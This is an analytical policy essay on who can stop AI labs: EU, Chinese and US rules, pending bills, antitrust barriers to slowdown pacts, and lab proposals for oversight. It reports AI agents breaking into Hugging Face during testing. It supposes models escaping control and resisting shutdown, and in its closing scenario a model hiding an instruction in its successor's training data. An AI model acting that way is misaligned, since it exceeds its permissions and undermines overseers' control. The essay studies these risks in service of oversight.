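The European Union's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents, examine a model and require its maker to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

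This gives the Commission the power to forbid a model, but a lab doesn't need its approval before release, and the act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The power also applies only in the EU, so a lab that dislikes the Commission's terms can sell elsewhere, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its Llama models out of the EU. Still, few lab heads would spend billions training a model they expected Europe to reject, so the threat may influence decisions the Commission has no power to make.

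China comes closer to requiring permission. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, it waits for their approval before launching. The rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, but the Chinese government's power over AI companies probably extends beyond these rules. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Few people in China would expect an AI company to resist a similar instruction.

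After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments also announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither gives one country any say over the other's labs.

### Who can say no

The table shows who outside a lab can forbid each decision on safety grounds under rules written for AI.

| | Start a training run | Use a model to build its successor | Release a model | Publish weights or methods |
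|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal government** | No | No | No, but a lab may volunteer for a review | No |
| **California, New York, Illinois** | No | No, but California collects summaries of the risks | No, but the lab must publish a report | No, but the report is also due for weights |
| **European Commission** | No | No | Yes, inside the EU | Weights, inside the EU; methods, no |
| **Chinese government** | Not under the 2023 rules | Not under the 2023 rules | Yes, for services to the public in China | No clear rule |
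| **Rival labs** | No | No | No | No |

So the head of an American lab still makes all four decisions, but must satisfy the Commission or the Chinese authorities to sell in their markets. That constraint doesn't apply to the training run or to using a model to build its successor.

Lawmakers have mostly treated AI as a product, and product rules usually begin to apply when something reaches a customer. But AI, unlike a toaster, can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and testing. Disclosure rules are starting to cover this earlier stage, and California asks about internal use, but a state can learn that a lab is taking a dangerous step and still be unable to prevent it.

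If a lab publishes a model's weights, the Commission can order it to take them down, but people who have already copied them will keep them. A useful rule would have to apply before publication. The US Commerce Department issued such a rule in January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models. It covered only weights that a company kept private, so a lab could have avoided it by publishing them. The department abandoned the rule four months later.

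### Three bills that would let someone stop a lab

Section 8 of the Frontier Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a lab's development, internal use or deployment of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model would have to contribute in one of several ways, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The secretary's first order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only by showing that the danger still existed. The lab could demand a hearing and go to court.

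*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, extends a suspension order to any later model that the lab trains largely on the suspended one. This is meant to stop a lab from shelving a dangerous model while training a new one on its outputs. The order binds the lab, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them, so a stranger who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

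A lab wouldn't need permission under this bill, though. It could go ahead until somebody noticed the danger and persuaded the secretary that it was imminent. That would work better against an escaped model than against a gradual loss of control. A lab might let AI do a little more of its research each month, with no single month looking like an emergency. The secretary might then never have grounds for an order, even if he expected serious trouble at the lab within two years.

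The largest labs would also have to hire a private assessor with a government licence. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. It would also judge whether a lab had reduced the danger enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. Amodei has no special right to weigh cures against risks for everyone else, and the bill would give part of that judgment to a firm that the lab chooses. The licence would give the firm some public standing, but the public couldn't dismiss the firm, and people harmed by a model it had approved could sue it only for wilful misconduct.

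The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the act might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, that would exclude a new model, which has earned nothing, when people know least about it.

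The Sanders-Casar bill, with its 20-year prison terms, would be the only one of the three to forbid anything in advance. Its effect depends on what counts as superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria include whether a model can speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Existing models already speed up research, and OpenAI's agents have shown they can break into other companies' systems. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban would apply to models that labs use today. If a model had to meet all of them, a lab might not learn that it had broken the law until it tried to switch the model off and failed.

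| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could stop a lab** | The commerce secretary | The Department of Homeland Security | Congress, by the ban itself |
| **When** | Once a catastrophe is imminent | After a serious incident | Before development |
| **Unreleased models** | Covered | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| **Heaviest penalty** | $10 million a day, and prosecution for wilful violations | $20 million a day | 20 years in prison |
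| **Progress by early December** | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it | In a House committee | Not passed by either house |

### What the elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes there. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. WLRN reported that Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax", and nothing suggests he would sign the Sanders-Casar ban.

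The Frontier Act had better prospects because it had sponsors from both parties, but the election has made that bipartisan support harder to maintain. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on labs in the areas that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover. This would give the labs one set of rules and Republicans the national standard they want. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would keep stricter state laws in place. Lau and colleagues report that she is also adding disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

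Obernolte has reason to hurry because Republicans control the House only until 3 January. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), they hope to use that time to pass an AI bill from the summer. It would set up a Commerce Department centre, with $100 million a year, to write and test safety rules. Lieu also wants a vote before January. If his Kill Switch Act has to wait, he will be in a stronger position, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

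The states may act sooner than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and many of their candidates had promised action on technology companies. If these states copy the existing laws, labs will have to write more reports but won't need permission for any more of their decisions. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that Congress will start with hearings and demands for documents. House Democrats have already asked five labs to report safety incidents within 48 hours. A committee with subpoena power can make a lab head explain a decision, but it can't reverse the decision.

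### Why the labs can't simply agree

The labs could agree to slow down without waiting for Congress, but they might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements among rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that if rivals merely agree to produce less, the agreement is illegal whatever their reasons. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, a court instead weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the rule of reason.

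So a lot depends on how the labs set up the deal. A promise by five labs to hold back their next generation of models for six months looks like an agreement to produce less. A joint programme of safety research, in which each lab still decides its own timetable, is much easier to defend, but it wouldn't solve the double bind, because each lab would still fear that the others were racing ahead.

Good intentions may not protect labs that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs that say competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

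European law poses the same problem. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, mentions the carmakers as a precedent. A pact between labs might make AI safer, whereas the carmakers' pact made the air dirtier, but in both cases rivals agree to hold back a technology that customers would otherwise get sooner. The carmakers' case also shows that companies don't always hold back for the public's benefit.

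Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the labs in September, days after Amodei's first essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports their claim that the labs had agreed to slow development, making subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, but object to companies arranging it among themselves. The case looks weak on what is public, because several chief executives have said they favour a slower pace but are not known to have agreed on one. It would look much stronger if the labs signed the sort of pact Amodei wants.

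Labs could owe substantial damages for an illegal slowdown. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month slowdown made each subscription worth 10% less. The loss comes to $120 million, and since antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their damages, the labs would owe $360 million. They could afford that, but the Sherman Act also allows prison terms of up to ten years for individuals. A general counsel would probably raise this with a lab head before he called a rival to discuss slowing down.

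### What the lawyers disagree about

Congress has made some antitrust exceptions for companies that work together. A law on joint research lets companies register a project, so that courts apply the rule of reason and plaintiffs can't recover triple damages. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the project, as a slowdown agreement would. A 2015 law also lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft would extend it to 2035. The 2015 law could cover labs that warn one another about an escaped agent, but not an agreement to stop training agents.

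The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when national defence requires them, and gives the companies a legal defence if someone sues. The federal government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. The same law might allow an agreement to slow AI development, but only if Trump supported it.

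In October AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). On the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint pause could save the leading labs billions of dollars in computing while their customers kept paying. The danger may still be real, but outsiders should be able to read any agreement and cancel it.

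Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance. One thought a standard-setting body could deal with safety under existing law. Another favored regulation in advance, saying the big developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep people safe. A third warned that if agencies began weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh every other social goal too. At least one would consider an exemption.

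Guidance is usually a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it plans to challenge a particular agreement. One of the experts preferred guidance to a statute because officials can more easily change or withdraw it when it becomes outdated. But the letter binds only the department, so the four subscribers could still sue. Labs that want protection from private lawsuits need a statute, and most of the experts don't want Congress to write one.

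Competition law lets rivals lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict all of them, so the labs could jointly ask Congress for a law that made them all slow down. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each called publicly for limits on AI, within hours of one another. Altman had said in September that OpenAI didn't need an exemption or new legislation to start work on safety, which is true of anything OpenAI does by itself.

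## How should responsibility be divided among researchers, labs and governments?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each proposed limits on what AI labs may do. Amodei wanted a government agency to enforce his limits, while Altman did not specify how his should be enforced. Any such plan has to settle who decides whether work goes ahead, who checks the facts behind that decision, who can stop the work, and who is accountable afterwards. Biologists have argued about these questions for longer than AI developers have, and they have tried some of the possible answers.

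### Who controls dangerous biology

In 2007 the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid set out a range of ways to control dual-use research, from leaving everything to scientists to leaving everything to the state.

| System | Who has the last word on a dangerous experiment |
|---|---|
| **Full autonomy** | The scientist |
| **Institutional control** | The university or company |
| **Joint control** | The institution, within rules that the government sets |
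| **Independent authority** | A body separate from both the government and the laboratories |
| **Full government control** | Officials |

They rejected leaving decisions to scientists alone or to officials alone. A scientist has a career at stake and may know nothing about security, while officials may suppress harmless work that they don't understand. Later writers have mostly divided the duties among several tiers instead of giving them all to one body. The World Health Organization did this in its 2022 guidance for scientists, institutions, funders, publishers and governments. Under the American policy that President Trump told officials to replace in 2025, scientists would first judge whether their own projects were dangerous, a committee at their institution would review the ones they flagged, and the funding agency would have to approve the riskiest.

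How many dangerous projects a tiered system catches depends on whether each tier reviews projects independently. Suppose the scientist, the committee and the funder each recognise 80% of the dangerous projects they look at. If all three look at every project independently, together they miss fewer than 1%. But if the committee sees only what the scientist flags, and the funder sees only what the committee passes on, a dangerous project is stopped only when all three recognise it, which happens 51% of the time. The American policy worked more like the second arrangement. Even if it had covered the drug-company researchers whose models designed thousands of poisons, it would have done little, because they had never thought of that misuse and would have had nothing to flag. A tiered system needs somebody who reviews projects without waiting for the people running them to raise a concern.

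### What the labs asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI in June 2026, but they disagreed about who could stop a lab. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block a release, whereas Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse one.

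In November Amodei went further and proposed five principles for a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out. Labs would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. A government agency, or testers it licenses, would test the models and audit the labs, and evaluators inside each lab would check what the lab actually does. After training a much more capable model, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait. Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet the safety standards for their level. The agency could forbid a lab to train, use or release a model that fell short of those standards or posed an unacceptable risk.

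The agency's power over training and internal use would close the biggest gap in current American law. The lab would still decide what to build, but it could go ahead only if the agency didn't object.

The plan would depend heavily on the quality of the risk assessments, and thezvi doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a determined lab couldn't game. He complains that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it takes more seriously. Evaluators with real access could check whether a lab does what its documents say, which is a good reason to treat their access as the most important part of the plan.

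Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* within hours of Amodei's proposal. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can still monitor what their models do, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

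OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity is hard to compare across labs because they split text into pieces differently. Suppose one model predicts a word in two pieces and gives each a one-in-four chance, while another predicts the word as a single piece and gives it a one-in-sixteen chance. The models are equally good at predicting the word, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 16.

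A shared rule could fix that by measuring per letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also admits a second weakness, which is harder to fix. Perplexity doesn't capture what a model gains by reasoning step by step, so a lab could stay within the perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

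Altman and Brockman don't say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Altman wrote that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Society should make that decision, but it can't do so without a procedure, and Altman hasn't proposed one.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI, which could write the common tests that OpenAI's limits require. But standards bodies usually leave enforcement to governments, insurers or customers, so stopping a lab would also require something like Amodei's agency.

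### A name, a supervisor and two clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues start with measures a lab could take next week. They want every lab to say publicly who inside it can stop a dangerous project, who outside checks its decisions, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They think a satisfactory answer must include a person's name, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that the lab has used or tested. They would rather a lab admit that nobody has ever used this power than describe a procedure.

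Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a named person own every important decision, and that the lab record the evidence and any objections before the decision is made. If it goes badly wrong, public reviewers would ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings. They wouldn't judge the owner by the result alone, because that would encourage people to avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. This should reduce the problem of many hands but wouldn't eliminate it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues don't want the owner to take all the blame for a failure of the whole organisation.

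A supervisor outside the lab would read the full records and have the authority to stop a project. The lab would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 60 days and its safety team needs 90 days to check each one. In a year it can build six models but check only four. The lab can check faster, build more slowly or use models it hasn't finished checking, and anyone who reads the published figures can ask which it has chosen.

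One lab can start alone because publishing these things doesn't require it to slow down or reveal how its models work. A later contract would give the supervisor the power to stop the lab, and a law would then make the arrangement permanent.

Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older safeguards, such as football referees and second signatures on payments, and found that nearly all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging evidence that such rules can work, but the list includes only safeguards that caught on, so it can't show how many similar rules didn't. Anthropic made its promise to pause in the same way and has since withdrawn it.

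| | Amodei's law | Altman and Brockman's limits | *Who Can Say No?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The lab, unless the agency objects | The lab, up to an agreed limit | A named person at the lab |
| **Who checks** | The agency or its licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Left open | An outside supervisor |
| **Who can stop it** | The agency | Left open | Someone in the lab now, and the supervisor once a contract or law allows it |
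| **Who answers afterwards** | The company, under ordinary liability law | Left open | The named person, in a public review |

Amodei's plan and the proposal in *Who Can Say No?* would work better together. Amodei's law could stop a lab but would hold only the company responsible for what happened. With a record that has a name on it, the agency would know whom to question.

### What 272 experts thought

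*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts on who should deal with the dangers of AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts rated 24 risks, from false information to AI-assisted weapons, over three rounds in late 2025.

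The experts thought that the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it (governments, regulators and standards organisations) bore the most responsibility for addressing the risks, and that users and the public were the most vulnerable. Labs and officials therefore have a weaker incentive to be careful, because other people would suffer most from a mistake.

The panel was also surprisingly hopeful about racing between developers. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. In a scenario where people took practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted weapons, but racing wasn't one of them. The experts apparently think it is easier to make racing safer than to make the capabilities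 it produces safer.

The experts' ratings of responsibility don't show how it should be divided. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of who can deal with a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. A lab might get a high rating because it understands its models, and a government because it can pass laws. Two experts who rated both highly could still disagree about which should make the final decision. The experts also read one another's reasons before revising their answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 272 separate judgments would be. The researchers describe the probabilities as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

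Even a unanimous panel of AI experts couldn't settle who ought to be responsible. The experts may be good judges of what a lab can prevent, but how much risk the public should accept, and from whom, is a political question on which they have no more authority than Amodei. Asking people who work outside AI the same questions would be useful. The experts also answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some may since have changed their minds about how far labs can control their own models.

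### Who would control the regulator?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he thought were hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it. It can also happen through the rules themselves. If complying costs every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic can easily afford it, but a start-up with $20 million can't enter the market.

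Anthropic's June plan would have exempted most start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covered only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. That is a good answer to the complaint about cost, but it doesn't address critics' worries about who the assessors would be. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the safety organisations likely to do the auditing have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so the company's friends would be judging its competitors.

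Some critics on the left fear another kind of capture, in which companies get weak rules that make them look responsible. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) gives the example of facial recognition. Activists wanted to ban the police from using it, but Washington state instead passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional. Brennan, Kak and Myers West suspected that Amodei, who had just called for a federal transparency standard, would help the industry replace stricter state laws with a mild national one. His November plan addresses much of that concern, because it would let the government block models and would leave states free to go further in most areas.

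It helps if labs don't choose their own assessors, whoever writes the rules. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published some evidence for this in 2013, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors became much less likely to pass factories that broke the limits, and the factories polluted less. AI models are harder to measure than pollution, and few people are qualified to assess them, but an agency could still collect a fee from every lab and assign the assessors itself.

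Even an honest regulator could be dangerous. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. His worry is fair, given that a federal court found in 2026 that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. An official who could forbid a lab to train its next model would have a much more powerful way to punish it.

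Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined procedure before it blocks anything. Congress could also require that each order give reasons and expire unless the agency renews it, as under the Frontier Act, and that a court hear any appeal within weeks. It could keep the power away from the Department of Defense, which buys the models. These safeguards wouldn't help if officials wrongly allowed a dangerous model, perhaps because a president wanted his country to win the race. The people at risk usually can't appeal against such a decision, as a lab can against an order to stop. The law could help by requiring the agency to publish the evaluators' advice whenever it overrules them.

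### Slow laws and foreign rivals

In June, Amodei compared the political system to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A law that sets precise tests for today's models may be out of date before it takes effect. Congress would only have to act once if it created an agency that could write the tests and change the waiting period.

California may act sooner. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom that would let the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency, put evaluators inside every major lab, and cap the computing power a company can devote to AI doing AI research. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan. Wiblin thinks limits on self-improving AI need to be in place within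 three to six months, or nine at most. He argues that labs couldn't move all their researchers out of the state in that time to escape its rules. They could challenge the rules in court, though, and a judge might suspend them for longer than that.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem because no American law binds them. Alberto writes that when Amodei first called for a slower pace, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". But Chinese labs learn a lot from American ones by training on the outputs of their models and copying methods they have already tested. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the US and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. So if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026)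 add in *How to pace the US frontier* that American labs would also have less worth stealing.

Amodei's waiting period would still shorten the United States' lead over China. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. That would use up more than half of a six- or seven-month lead if Chinese labs didn't slow down at all, and less if they did. The estimates are too rough to work out how much less, but they make it unlikely that one such rule would put China ahead.

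Amodei also wants tight controls on selling chips to China, which would help protect the American lead while American labs slowed down. But they also make it harder to get China to agree to slow down. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The United States can probably risk slowing down first, but it may have to offer China something later to get it to follow.

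### Pacing or a ban

Gould and Bostock meant their result to show that the waiting period is too short. It would gain four months, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September the world needed. The wait gains so little because a lab can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. They found that a 14-day wait gains 37 days, so each extra day of waiting gains about two. At that rate, a 90-day wait would gain about six months, and gaining a year would require a wait of about six months. A longer wait, or a cap on computing power like California's, could be combined with the other parts of Amodei's plan.

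Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further and ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote on the evening Amodei published his essay. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (2026).

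A ban and a waiting period would need much of the same oversight. Under either, someone would have to define which models are covered, inspect the labs, and act on the findings, because outlawing a secret training run doesn't make it easier to detect. Once the safeguards existed, Khanna's ban would also start to resemble a permit system.

Amodei's and Khanna's plans differ mainly in what labs may do before the government decides. Amodei's lets a lab go ahead once it has done its tests and waited, unless the agency objects, while Khanna's lets nobody go ahead until the government has acted. If the agency fails to act because it is understaffed or afraid of the president, labs can continue under Amodei's plan but must wait under Khanna's, which would delay treatment for any patients whose cures depend on them.

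So which is better depends largely on whether labs can make self-improving AI safe in the time they have. Amodei believes they can, but has given little evidence. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Taken seriously, that position supports Khanna's default, at least for AI that builds its successors without people involved.

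### One decision, with a law and without

Suppose a lab has just trained a model that is much better at AI research than its last one, and the lab head wants a thousand copies to start building the next model. In one case, Congress has passed Amodei's plan, with a 60-day wait, and in the other it has passed nothing. The division of duties below draws on parts of several of the proposals.

| | With a law | Without a law |
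|---|---|---|
| **Researcher** | Reports what the tests show, and uses the model only for safety work during the wait | Does the same, and refuses to start the research if no outsider has checked the model |
| **Lab head** | Decides whether to seek to use the model, and signs the case for it | Sets a wait, publishes it and gives an outsider the power to extend it |
| **Board** | Tests the lab head's case and can reject it | Must approve the use, because no agency will look at it |
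| **Evaluator** | Checks the tests and the lab's records, and reports to the regulator | Reports to the board, and publishes any disagreement |
| **Regulator** | Lets the wait end, extends it or forbids the use | Doesn't exist, so legislators have the duty to create one |

With the law in place, the wait begins when the lab sends the evaluator a hash of the model, an idea from *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026). A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. The evaluator can therefore confirm later that the lab is using the tested model, without keeping a copy that someone might steal.

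On day 20 a researcher notices that, in one test, the model put a hidden instruction into the training data for its successor. She suspects a fault in the test, but she still has to report it, because the evaluator may know of a similar case at another lab. The evaluator repeats the test 200 times and sees nothing wrong. This is reassuring, but a model that did this 1.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing 200 clean runs. At that rate, about 15 of a thousand working copies would tamper with the next model.

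The evaluator can tell the regulator all this, but the regulator should decide whether it is safe enough. That decision requires weighing a risk to everyone against the benefits of faster research, and the regulator acts for the public. Suppose the regulator extends the wait by 30 days and asks for more tests. A thousand clean runs would bring the highest plausible failure rate down to about 0.3%, or three copies in a thousand. The regulator might then let the wait end, on condition that people check everything the copies add to the training data.

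Suppose the next model has the fault anyway and breaks into a hospital's computers. The researcher has done her duty, although she would be at fault if she had kept quiet. The evaluator answers for how well it ran the tests, and the regulator answers to Congress for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The lab head has to explain why he went ahead, and if he skipped the checks on the training data, he is to blame whatever the regulator allowed. The directors may be to blame too if they promised him a bonus for finishing the next model by spring. Under Amodei's plan, the hospital can sue the company for negligence even if the company obeyed the law.

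The law needs an exception for emergencies. If a rogue model is already doing damage and only the new model can stop it, annawang would let the auditor approve the new model's early use for that purpose alone, and a public body would then have to confirm or cancel the approval. The law also needs a way to catch models that the lab doesn't report. Annawang's scheme relies on the lab to say first whether a model is capable enough for the rule to apply, and penalizes the lab if it was wrong. Oversight in biology has the same weakness, because nobody looks at what the scientist hasn't flagged. An evaluator who works inside the lab and can see every training run would help fix this.

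Without a law, the lab head has more to do. Anthropic already requires itself to wait 14 days, but it can shorten the wait at any time. A lab head who wanted a firmer rule could sign the kind of contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, which would let the evaluator extend the wait, and could agree not to cancel the contract without 90 days' public notice. The researcher can report the hidden instruction to a regulator, if there is one, and leave the decision to others. If there isn't, and the lab head tells her to start the copies working before anyone outside the lab has looked at them, she and her colleagues may be the only people who can stop him.

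If a regulator has had 60 days to object and hasn't, the lab head has some reason to think that a public body finds the risk acceptable. Without a regulator, he has no such evidence, so he should go ahead only if the evaluator and the board have both explicitly agreed. Even then, they can't accept the risk on the public's behalf, which is a reason to start with fewer copies and keep to work that people can check. If it goes wrong, he may have to answer in court, since California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

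A careless rival might not wait at all. If Gould and Bostock's figures hold for a single lab, a 14-day wait would set it back about five weeks and a 60-day wait about four months, which could be its whole lead. If the lab head thinks losing the lead would make everyone less safe, he should have to convince his board with more than a description of his rival. If the same evaluator also works inside the rival lab, he can ask it to tell both boards which lab is being more careful, as far as confidentiality allows, before he starts the copies working.
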